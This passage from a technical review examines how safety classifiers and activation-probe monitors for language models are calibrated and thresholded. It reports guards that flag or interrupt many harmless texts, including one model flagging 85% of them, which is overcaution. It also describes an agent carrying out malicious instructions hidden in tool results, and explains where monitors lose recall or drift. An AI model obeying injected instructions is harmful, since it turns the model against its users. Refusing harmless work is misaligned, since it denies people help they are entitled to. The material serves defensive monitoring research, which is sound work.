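On the full example data, the frequencies already rise from bin to bin, so isotonic regression reproduces them exactly. In a small sample, they may sometimes fall. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 random outputs, of which about four score 0.30 and six score 0.40. If all four outputs at 0.30 and five of the six at 0.40 happen to be harmful, the frequencies are 100% and 83%, in the wrong order. Isotonic regression merges the two groups and gives all ten outputs a score of 0.90. That tie removes the operating point with 54% recall and an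 FPR of 0.06%. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3. An engineer can avoid this loss by keeping the raw scores for filtering and using the corrected ones only as probabilities.

*UCCI* (2026) uses corrected scores to decide when a small language model should hand a query to a larger one. It reports an ECE of 12% without correction, 8% with temperature scaling and 3% with isotonic regression. It measured these on the same examples it used for fitting, which favours isotonic regression, the more flexible method. It also reports that isotonic regression corrects an error that rises and falls as the score increases, but a non-decreasing function can only flatten the scores over such a range, not restore their correct order.

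Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana fitted corrections on between 32 and 8,192 labelled cases. Platt scaling did better below about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the classifier, and isotonic regression did at least as well with 1,000 or more. To limit overfitting, Platt's method replaces the labels 1 and 0 with the slightly less extreme targets (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of positive and negative cases. With 10 harmful and 990 harmless examples, the targets are 0.917 and 0.001. The labelled cases must be new to the classifier, because if it ranks its own training examples perfectly, a correction fitted on them turns every score into 0 or 1.

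Positive cases made up between 3% and 53% of the examples in each of the eight problems, so 1,000 labels always included at least a few dozen positives. At a prevalence of 1%, they would include about 10. A developer can do better by using the scores to choose which outputs to label. The scores in the top bins matter most to a reviewer. In the four-bin example, only 100 labels from each bin would be needed to estimate the frequency of positives to within about 6 percentage points in the top bin and about 9 in the next.

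The same 400 labels give only a poor estimate of how often outputs in the lowest bin are harmful. The 100 labeled outputs from that bin would probably all be harmless, which rules out only frequencies of harm above about 3%. As many as 2,900 or so of the bin's 96,000 outputs could still be harmful, when the true number is 48. A small sample can therefore correct the high scores well enough to set priorities for review, but it leaves the number of missed harms almost unknown.

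### Corrections that need no labels

Two other methods try to do without labels. *Contextual calibration* runs the classifier on a text without content, such as a single space, and treats the result as the classifier's bias. *Batch calibration* uses the average score over a batch of unlabelled texts instead. For a safe-or-harmful classifier, once the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, both methods amount to subtracting a constant from every logit:

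logit(corrected score) = logit(s) − logit(r)

where r is the score for the blank text or the average score of the batch. This is Platt scaling with a fixed at 1 and b chosen without looking at any outcomes. The ranking stays the same within a batch, but scores from batches with different averages are no longer comparable.

Batch calibration moves the average score to 0.5, which makes sense only if harmful and harmless texts are about equally common. The four-bin classifier's average score is 0.106. Batch calibration would raise its top score to 0.85, close to the true 0.90, but would also raise its lowest score from 0.10 to 0.48. The ECE would rise to 48%.

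Liu and colleagues tested batch calibration and contextual calibration on guards, using seven datasets of prompts and four of responses. Batch calibration worsened the average ECE on prompts for all six guards that can classify them, while contextual calibration improved it for five. They recommend contextual calibration for prompts when no labelled data are available.

That recommendation looks weaker on closer inspection. Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, so any correction that raises all the scores will look good on them. Llama Guard 2 gives a blank prompt a 98.9% chance of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies the guard's odds of harm by 90 for every text. Without the two harmful-only datasets, the correction raises Llama Guard 2's average ECE from 20.7% to 22.0%, and the improvement also disappears for two of the other four guards. A more basic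 problem is that a blank prompt really is safe, so a guard that confidently rates it safe isn't showing a bias. On responses, contextual calibration made seven of nine guards worse.

### Two studies of guards with very different results

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets, one of which consists of attacks. Without correction, the lowest average ECE on the ordinary datasets was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for responses, from MD-Judge. These figures are calculated from each guard's confidence in the label it assigns.

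They then fitted a temperature for each guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes many harmless questions worded like harmful ones, and applied it to all the datasets. On prompts, the change in average ECE ranged from a fall of 2.2 points to a rise of 0.1. The largest fall, for the original Llama Guard, came mostly from XSTest itself, where the ECE dropped from 20.5% to 9.4%. Without XSTest, that guard's average fell by only 0.7 points. On responses, eight of the nine guards improved, by at most 3.3 points, but MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

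*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, has much more encouraging results. It covers 18 guards from four families, including Llama Guard, on 10 benchmarks. Their ECE ranged from 6% to 28% before correction and fell below 2.5% in most cases after isotonic regression, Platt scaling or temperature scaling.

The studies start from similar levels of error and share a family of guards, so most of the difference must come from the corrections. One possible cause is the data used to fit them. Liu and colleagues tested this on the WildGuardMix dataset by fitting a second temperature on 100 examples from its training portion. The table gives the ECE on the test portion.

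| Guard | Text | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Temperature from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | prompts | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | prompts | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | prompts | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard | responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

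Fitting the temperature on the same dataset reduced the error in every case, by 18% to 30%, whereas the XSTest temperature barely changed the error or increased it. But the remaining error is far above 2.5%, and chance accounts for little of it. Perfectly calibrated scores would show an ECE of only about 2% with about 1,700 test prompts spread evenly over eight bins.

The type of correction probably explains much of the rest. On WildGuardMix, the original Llama Guard missed 61% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless ones. At these rates, its "unsafe" label was right about 93% of the time and its "safe" label about 67%. Scaling by a single temperature gives scores of 0.99 and 0.01 the same confidence, so it can't correct for this difference between the labels, but Platt scaling, which adds a constant, and isotonic regression can.

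The range of temperatures searched may also affect how much error temperature scaling removes. Liu and colleagues allowed temperatures only up to 5. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used the same limit for ShieldGemma guards, which started with an ECE above 48%. The fitted temperature reached that limit and removed only 20% to 34% of the error, so a higher temperature might have removed more. Combining temperature scaling with extra training on reworded texts cut the error by almost half.

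### What one temperature can do with enough data

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) used more labels and allowed higher temperatures. The benchmark combines about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven existing safety datasets. Hu asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each text, fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the texts, and measured the ECE on the other half. The table gives averages over 20 such splits.

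| Model | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

Five of the six temperatures are above 5, so capping the temperature at 5 would have left those models over-confident. About 700 labels from the right mixture of texts brought five of the six models to an ECE of around 5% or less. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature reduced ECE from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard that was better calibrated to begin with.

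The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85% of the harmless texts. Adjusting the temperature can lower such a model's confidence in its flags but can't turn any of them into a pass. The pooled figures also make all six models look somewhat better calibrated than they are, because errors in opposite directions on different datasets can cancel. For example, OLMo's uncorrected ECE is 12.7% on the pooled texts but averages 17.2% when measured on each dataset separately.

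Together, these results mean that fitting on the same kind of data is necessary to explain the ICML result, but not sufficient. Even on matching data, none of Hu's six models got below 2.5% with temperature scaling alone. If the deferral study fitted its corrections on examples from each benchmark, the greater flexibility of Platt scaling and isotonic regression could plausibly explain the rest. If it fitted them on other data, its result would be much more surprising and useful to developers.

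The need for matching data is a real drawback because a guard's calibration error varies from one set of tests to another. ShieldGemma 9B had an average ECE of 11.9% in the tests by Lek and colleagues, 17.8% in Hu's and above 48% in *Guarding the Meaning*. Even well-corrected benchmark scores would need adjusting for the prevalence of unsafe outputs in real traffic. The first two positions differ little for a developer with labelled outputs from its own traffic. A developer who downloads a guard and has no such labels can't assume that someone else's correction will help.

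### What a corrected score is good for

The deferral study used its corrected scores to run a cascade, in which a guard with two billion parameters sends texts with uncertain scores to one with eight billion. The cascade came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost.

Calibration can matter for such a rule because it determines which texts count as uncertain. In the four-bin example, the raw scores closest to 0.5 are in the top bin, where 90% of outputs are harmful and a second check would change few decisions. After correction, the third bin's scores are closest to 0.5, and about a third of its outputs are harmless. An engineer could also find the two cut-offs on the raw scores by trial, but the correction makes them easier to find. The savings show that the smaller guard's ranking is good enough for choosing which texts to pass on.

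Correcting a classifier's calibration after training can't make its scores rank outputs well if they didn't already. Shen's Gemma 3 model had an ECE of 3.0% after Platt scaling, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52, little better than guessing. In Murphy's terms, the correction removed the reliability penalty, but the scores still had almost no resolution. Correction also can't separate outputs that have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also tested a guard that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one.

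Calibration also doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate, as *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out for both temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Calibration makes each score match the share of outputs at that score that are harmful, but this doesn't determine what share of all harmless outputs lies above a threshold. A developer who has promised to flag at most 0.1% of harmless outputs still has to check the threshold on harmless outputs.

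Hu's results for human review show how separate calibration and ranking are. When every decision was automated, OLMo mislabeled 32.2% of texts and Gemma 17.3%. Sending the half of the texts with the least confident labels to reviewers left error rates of 24.7% for OLMo and 8.4% for Gemma on the other half. OLMo had the lower ECE before correction, but review helped it less because its confidence was a worse guide to which of its labels were wrong. Fitting a temperature would not change which texts go to reviewers.

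## Whether the ranking holds at low false-positive rates

Recalibration doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't fix a filter that ranks outputs poorly. When nearly all traffic is harmless, only the top of the ranking matters. In a million harmless outputs, a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% means 10,000 false alarms, and an FPR of 0.1% means 1,000. OpenAI's harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is equivalent to 86 harmful turns per million. Even if a classifier caught all 86, only about one flag in 117 would be correct at an FPR of 1%, and about one in 13 at 0.1%. Anthropic's production filter flags 0.05% of traffic, so it has to work at a similarly low FPR.

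Repeated checks make the problem worse. If a system checks a harmless conversation n times, and each check has an independent chance p of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a false-positive rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 20 checks is 18% when p is 1% and 2% when p is 0.1%. Checks on the same conversation are rarely independent, so the true figure is usually lower. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports results for ResponseGuard, a label-only guard that rescored each answer after every new sentence and stopped it if the score reached 0.5. It interrupted 95% of harmful answers but also 28.5% of harmless ones, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 4.3%.

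### Two classifiers with the same AUROC

Suppose one classifier ranks 90% of harmful outputs above every harmless one and the other 10% below every harmless one, giving an AUROC of 0.90. A second classifier ranks every harmful output above exactly 90% of the harmless ones, also giving an AUROC of 0.90. At an FPR of 1%, the first catches 90% of harmful outputs and the second catches none, because the second ranks 10% of harmless outputs above every harmful one.

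A classifier can have a high AUROC and still have low recall at a low false-positive rate (FPR). If every harmful output outranked exactly 98% of harmless ones, the AUROC would be 0.98, but recall at 1% FPR would be zero. The AUROC averages recall over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight.

A more useful measure is *recall at a fixed FPR*, the highest recall that any threshold achieves without exceeding the chosen FPR. The four-bin classifier has an AUROC of 0.972, but its recall is 80.2% with the FPR capped at 1% and 54.0% with a cap of 0.1%. *Partial AUROC* averages recall over a range of low FPRs, from 0 to a limit α:

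partial AUROC = (1/α) ∫₀^α recall(f) df

With α at 1%, the two invented classifiers score 0.90 and 0.

Classifiers with similar AUROCs can differ greatly in recall at low false-positive rates (FPRs). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, compared classifiers that detect high-stakes user inputs. Adding an activation probe to a classifier based on the words alone raised the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.957, but it raised recall from 38% to 64% at thresholds meant to keep the FPR below 5%. The actual FPRs were 0.3% without the probe and 0.7% with it, so a slightly looser threshold probably explains some of the gain in recall.

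In another of Gao's tests, an AI agent read tool results that contained malicious instructions, and probes predicted whether it would carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so at least once in ten attempts. This was partly because of the threshold, which Gao had set for an FPR of at most 5%. The probe flagged none of the 75 harmless cases either, so a lower threshold might have caught some of the 38. The two results also aren't directly comparable, because the AUROC is for single attempts and the detection figure is for groups of up to ten.

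Developers can train a classifier for the part of the ranking they need. When Gao trained one to maximise partial AUROC for FPRs up to 10%, its full AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual FPR fell. This shows that full AUROC and recall at a low-FPR threshold can move in opposite directions. It does not show that the training method works, because Gao had already seen the test results before trying it, and a version aimed at FPRs up to 5% reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

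### Reasoning improves accuracy and lowers recall

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects recall at low FPRs. Models had to label prompts and responses from nine safety benchmarks as safe or unsafe, and to detect *hallucinations* (here, answers that the supplied documents don't support) on six sets of questions. Each model did both tasks with and without written reasoning. With or without reasoning, the score came from the probabilities of the two labels, as in other guard models.

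They tested five general-purpose models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B as a safety classifier and tested two existing hallucination detectors, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, weighted by each benchmark's size.

| Measure | Safety classifier, no reasoning | Safety classifier, reasoning | Lynx-8B, no reasoning | Lynx-8B, reasoning |
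|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 76.9% | 80.6% | 71.9% | 83.0% |
| AUROC | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.876 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 40.0% | 13.8% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 54.8% | 32.2% | 53.8% | 53.0% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 62.6% | 46.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Reasoning made both classifiers more accurate but cut the safety classifier's recall at 1% FPR by almost two thirds. A developer who chose by AUROC would turn reasoning on for Lynx-8B and lose 11 percentage points of recall at 1% FPR. Reasoning also lowered average recall at 1% FPR on both tasks for all eight models that had no special training, by 2 to 24 percentage points on the safety task.

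On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, reasoning raised the safety classifier's accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered its AUROC from 0.950 to 0.921. Without reasoning, the classifier ranked these texts better, but 0.5 was a poor threshold for it, which explains some of the accuracy gain.

Without reasoning, the safety classifier gave many scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With reasoning, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for texts it labelled wrongly. To see how this happened, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the score. The score for one harmless text rose from 0.09 to 0.99. Scores also rose, on average, across all the texts that the models wrongly flagged after reasoning. Some rise was inevitable, since a text counted as wrongly flagged only if its final score was above 0.5, but that cutoff did not require scores so close to 1.

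Reasoning corrects many mistakes. Before any fine-tuning and without reasoning, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Reasoning cleared 705 of them and added 63 new false alarms, leaving 453. That helps at a threshold of 0.5. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, if the remaining false alarms have some of the highest scores, they matter more than the corrected ones.

Ranking can fail badly at low false-positive rates (FPRs), as it did on XSTest, where many harmless requests look harmful. With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier caught 97.4% of harmful responses at a threshold of 0.5, with an FPR of 17.9%. At an FPR of 5% it caught 2.6%, and at 1% it caught none, because harmless responses had the highest scores. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at an FPR of 1%.

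This comparison is the most direct evidence that moderate scores can rank outputs better than confident ones, because it covers the same tasks and texts with and without reasoning. Extreme scores don't by themselves make a ranking worse, since a strictly increasing function could push all the moderate scores close to 0 or 1 without changing recall at any FPR. Reasoning lowers recall because it gives some harmless texts scores equal to or higher than those of harmful ones.

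The size of the loss also depends on the instructions. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall with reasoning on one benchmark of chatbot prompts rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Turning reasoning off still gave better results overall. All these figures use a separate threshold for each benchmark. A developer with mixed traffic would have to use one shared threshold, which might lower recall with or without reasoning.

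### Confidence stated in words, and combined scores

A model can also state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which helps when a developer can't see token probabilities. These stated scores worked poorly at low false-positive rates (FPRs). The table gives QwQ-32B's average recall on the safety benchmarks at 1% FPR, using the same instructions for both kinds of score.

| Score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
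|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On three of the nine benchmarks, stated confidence had zero recall both with and without reasoning. Yet the two kinds of score put the texts in mostly the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it, where 1 would mean identical orders. Chegini and colleagues attribute the poor recall to how few distinct values the models give. If a model gives 3% of the harmless texts a confidence of 95 and no text a higher one, no threshold produces an FPR between 0 and 3%. Reasoning may have helped here by making the stated numbers more informative.

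Averaging the scores a model gives with and without reasoning can keep some of the benefits of both. Suppose two texts both score 1.00 with reasoning but 0.70 and 0.40 without it. Their averages are 0.85 and 0.70, so the scores without reasoning break the tie. On questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of hallucinations at a 1% false-positive rate without reasoning, 70.6% with it, and 79.2% when the two scores were averaged.

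The safety results are less encouraging. Compared with no reasoning, averaging raised recall at 1% FPR by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points for three of the five general-purpose models and lowered it by 1.7 and 3.1 points for the other two. It also requires the model to write out its reasoning every time, which is a long delay in safety filtering for so little extra recall. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict, while ResponseGuard took 0.07 seconds.

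### Ties at zero and one

Scores are *saturated* when they are so close to 0 or 1 that many become equal. The reasoning guard in that study reads both images and text. Almost all its scores are saturated, and at 1% FPR it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Suppose 80% of harmful outputs and 3% of harmless ones score exactly 1, and the rest score 0. A threshold of 1 gives 80% recall at an FPR of 3%, and the only stricter option is to flag nothing. Recalibration can't separate the tied outputs. A developer could flag a random third of those that score 1, which would lower the FPR to 1% but also cut recall to 27%. The AUROC is 0.885, which doesn't show that the classifier has no useful threshold below a 3% FPR.

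Some ties come only from rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, every score above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Two outputs with logits of 7 and 12 would tie, even though their logits are far apart. An engineer can avoid this by saving the difference between the logits of the two labels instead of the final score. This preserves the classifier's original ranking, which may still be poor.

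Na's earlier study, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), found a similar gap on text alone. At a 1% false-positive rate, a classifier with 395 million parameters, trained only on labels, caught 44.8% of harmful texts, while a larger reasoning guard trained on the same examples caught 10.1%. Their overall performance at the default threshold was almost equal. Na points out that rescaling the scores could not close this gap. But the two guards also differ in architecture and in the models they started from, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. *Reasoning's Razor* is better evidence on the effect of reasoning because it compares each model with and without it.

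### Monitors compared at the same false-positive rate

Comparing recall at a fixed FPR can also reverse a choice between activation probes and ordinary text classifiers. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of detecting harmful prompts from the activations of 15 language models. The test set contained 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that harmful ones often looked innocent and harmless ones looked suspicious.

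The researchers used each model's own refusals as the benchmark. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, then compared how many harmful prompts each monitor flagged. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall at the matched FPR |
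|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Neural-network probe | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Neural network reading the text only | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.779 | 43.9% |

The first four monitors have almost the same AUROC, but their recall differs by up to 8 points. The fifth, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless examples. It has the lowest AUROC in the table and the highest recall. At the position just before the reply, however, its score closely follows whether the model is about to refuse, so it may miss harmful requests that the model is willing to answer. Those are the requests for which a separate monitor is most needed.

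These results depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used to measure the false-positive rate. Mishra and colleagues also set thresholds using only harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination". The linear probe then caught 47 percentage points more harmful prompts than the models' own refusals did. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a *jailbreak* (an attempt to bypass a model's safety training), while the models refused only 4% of them.

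The matched FPR is also far above 1%. It is estimated from only about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model, so a measured FPR of 4.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 7%.

### How many harmless examples a low rate requires

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless examples and flags only outputs that score above it. The chance that the true FPR exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the developer needs

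m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and setting the threshold requires at least 59 harmless examples for an FPR limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The examples must be independent and come from the same source as the traffic. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless tasks for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 required for even a 10% limit. Gao's rule therefore flagged nothing, so its FPR of zero was not evidence that the monitor was good.

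These are minimum numbers, and a developer who uses them has to set a very strict threshold. With 10,000 harmless examples, the developer could set the threshold at the fifth-highest score and still be 95% confident that the FPR was at most 0.1%. The expected FPR would then be about 0.05%, half the allowed rate, and the classifier would lose some recall as a result.

Estimating an FPR of 0.1% to within about 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, requires roughly 100 false alarms, and so about 100,000 harmless examples. Redwood's 97,586 harmless test snippets would be about enough. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so a 0.1% limit allows no false alarms. *Reasoning's Razor* reports recall at 0.1% FPR of 19.8% without reasoning and 3.7% with it, but on benchmarks this small, a single high-scoring harmless text can determine the result.

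Developers can get much of this data from ordinary traffic, but at such low rates the flag rate is a poor estimate of the FPR. If 100 of 100,000 outputs are harmful and the classifier catches 90 of them, an FPR of 0.1% adds about 100 false alarms. The flag rate is then 0.19%, almost twice the FPR. Developers can correct the estimate by labelling only the 190 flagged outputs, since nearly all of the other 99,810 are harmless.

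## Whether a threshold holds when the data or the model change

A developer who relies on a ranking finds a threshold on past data, then applies it to outputs that nobody has labelled. By then users may be asking about different things, and the company may have replaced the model that the classifier watches. The threshold can stop working for several reasons, which need different repairs:

- **The order changes.** New harmful outputs score below harmless ones, so no threshold separates them. The AUROC falls, and only a better classifier helps.
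- **The scores move but the order holds.** Suppose every output in the four-bin example scores 0.10 higher than before. The AUROC is still 0.972, but a threshold of 0.30 now flags 3.1% of harmless outputs instead of 0.2%, about fifteen times as many.
- **Prevalence changes.** Recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) at the threshold stay the same, but calibrated scores need the correction for prevalence.

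An attacker can move scores deliberately, but ordinary changes in traffic and models do it too.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods use past cases to set a limit on future errors. They work with any score, calibrated or not, so they suit someone who trusts only the score's ranking.

Suppose a developer has 999 harmful outputs and wants to miss at most 1% of future ones. The developer sorts the 999 by score and sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so the filter misses nine of them. If a new harmful output comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The filter misses the new output only if its score falls in one of the ten lowest places, which has a 10 in 1,000 chance, or 1%.

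This argument depends on *exchangeability*. The past examples and the new output are exchangeable if they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Someone who saw all 1,000 shuffled together could not tell which one was new. Independent draws from an unchanging source meet this condition.

*Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the idea to other kinds of loss. Each past example i has a loss L_i(t) at threshold t, between 0 and a maximum B, and lowering the threshold must never increase it. The developer picks the highest threshold for which

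(L_1(t) + … + L_n(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on the next output is then at most α. The extra B allows for the worst that the new output could do. If a miss counts as 1, then with 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the misses plus one can't exceed ten, so at most nine harmful outputs may pass. The losses can also reflect severity, but large harms then use up the limit quickly. With harms of up to 1,000 and a limit of 1 on the average, a developer needs at least 999 examples, and with exactly 999 the rule tolerates no loss on any of them.

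The same rule limits false alarms. If the threshold flags at most nine of 999 harmless outputs, the expected false positive rate is at most 1%. *ConformalGuard* pointed out that recalibration alone does not provide such a limit.

The guarantee holds only on average over the samples the developer might have drawn. A threshold set to flag nine of 999 harmless outputs has a true FPR above 1% in about 46% of samples. In 95% of samples, the true FPR is between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

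The method also cannot improve a poor ranking. In the four-bin example, 4.8% of harmful outputs have the lowest score, so a 1% limit on misses requires a threshold of 0.10, where the filter flags everything. With a 5% limit, the threshold can be 0.20 and the false positive rate is 3.1%.

Finding 999 harmful outputs is also hard, because at a prevalence of 1% it takes about 100,000 random outputs. Labelling 999 random outputs instead would give a useless guarantee, because only about ten of them would be harmful. The rule would then ensure only that missed harmful outputs make up at most 1% of all outputs, and a filter that lets almost everything through can meet that limit.

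A guarantee based only on harmful examples survives a change in prevalence, since the harmful outputs still look the same. It fails when the harmful outputs change, and unlabelled scores can't always reveal this. Two services could have identical scores after a change, even though the new low-scoring outputs are all harmless in one and include a new kind of harm in the other. Any method that uses only the scores must set the same threshold for both, so it can't limit the misses in both. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a related proof about probes that predict a model's errors, which shows that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated after every possible update.

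### Moving a threshold from one set of rules to another

How far real thresholds drift depends on how different the new data are. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested detectors on written cases that either follow or break a rule, in 20 domains including data protection, health privacy, finance and online platform policies. Their own detector is an activation probe that takes the difference between a model's average activations on compliant and violating cases. It scores a new case by how far its activations lie in that direction, so it needs no training in the usual sense.

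They fitted the probe and its threshold in one domain and tested them in another, for all 380 ordered pairs of domains.

| Measure | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| FPR of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | 7% for the median pair, at least 26% for one pair in 20 |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 2.3% | 15.6%, and about 40% or more for one pair in 20 |
| Accuracy with the threshold midway between the classes | 90.3% | 88.0% |

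The ranking got only slightly worse, but the threshold and the probabilities both became unreliable. Both depend on the scores' absolute values, so they fail together. If every logit rises by 1, an output with a true 5% chance of harm gets a score of 12.5%, and every threshold acts as if it were one logit lower. Platt scaling can't prevent this, because its two constants were also fitted on data from the old domain.

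Some domains had only 16 harmless test cases, so chance accounts for part of the spread in FPR. Transfer between these 20 domains may also be unusually easy. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case, the AUROC stayed at 0.955, so the probe must detect general signs of wrongdoing that many domains share.

When the training and test data differed more, the ranking of examples changed too. Another test combined compliance cases, questions for professional advisers and seven collections of ordinary harmful content, for eleven sources in all. Probes fitted on ten of the sources had an average AUROC of 0.728 on the eleventh, compared with 0.849 for probes fitted on the same source they were tested on. A probe fitted only on the harmful-content collections had an AUROC of 0.294 on questions about finance, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Resetting the threshold can't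 fix this because it doesn't change how the probe ranks the examples.

Changing only the threshold can greatly improve an existing guard's performance. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, built to detect harmful content, ranked the compliance cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908. But at its usual threshold it flagged only 8% of violations, and its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.16. When Sadhu and colleagues reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs from each domain, F1 rose to 0.77. With all the available labels it reached 0.80. Flagging everything would score 0.67, because half the cases are violations. Even so, ten pairs per domain brought most of the improvement, which suggests that a few labels can be enough to make a guard that ranks well more useful.

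### False alarms on real users' prompts

Developers often set thresholds using clean, harmless prompts, which are plentiful in public collections. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this practice. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which people had typed into a real chatbot.

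The detectors monitored four language models. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and harmful examples, layer by layer. GradSafe uses gradients, the values used to adjust a model during training, and HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. The last detector, a baseline, uses only how improbable the text is according to a language model. The table gives the share of harmless ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

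| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable text | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Nineteen of the 20 rates are above 5%. On prompts from WildChat, 19 of 20 were again too high.

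A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so Tehabsim and colleagues calculated how high the measured FPR could plausibly be if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable. The limit was about 9%, and most of the rates exceed it even after allowing for the number of comparisons. For MTK, thresholds from equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms on other ToxicChat prompts than the Dolly thresholds did, so the small sample wasn't the main problem there either.

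For MTK and the linear probe, part of the cause is easy to avoid. Both had used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and they gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts, so a threshold chosen on Dolly was too low for real users' prompts. Developers should set the threshold on prompts from sources they didn't train on, not just on new prompts from the same sources. The shared source can't be the whole explanation, since the baseline has no stored examples and its FPR still more than doubled.

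Resetting MTK's thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought its false positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the average share of known jailbreaks it caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0% with Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% with Llama 3. With the earlier thresholds, MTK had raised two to five times as many false alarms as the developer intended.

Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still not exactly. This fits Anthropic's experience, where systems using thresholds set on WildChat refused fewer production queries than intended, in one case only about a third as many.

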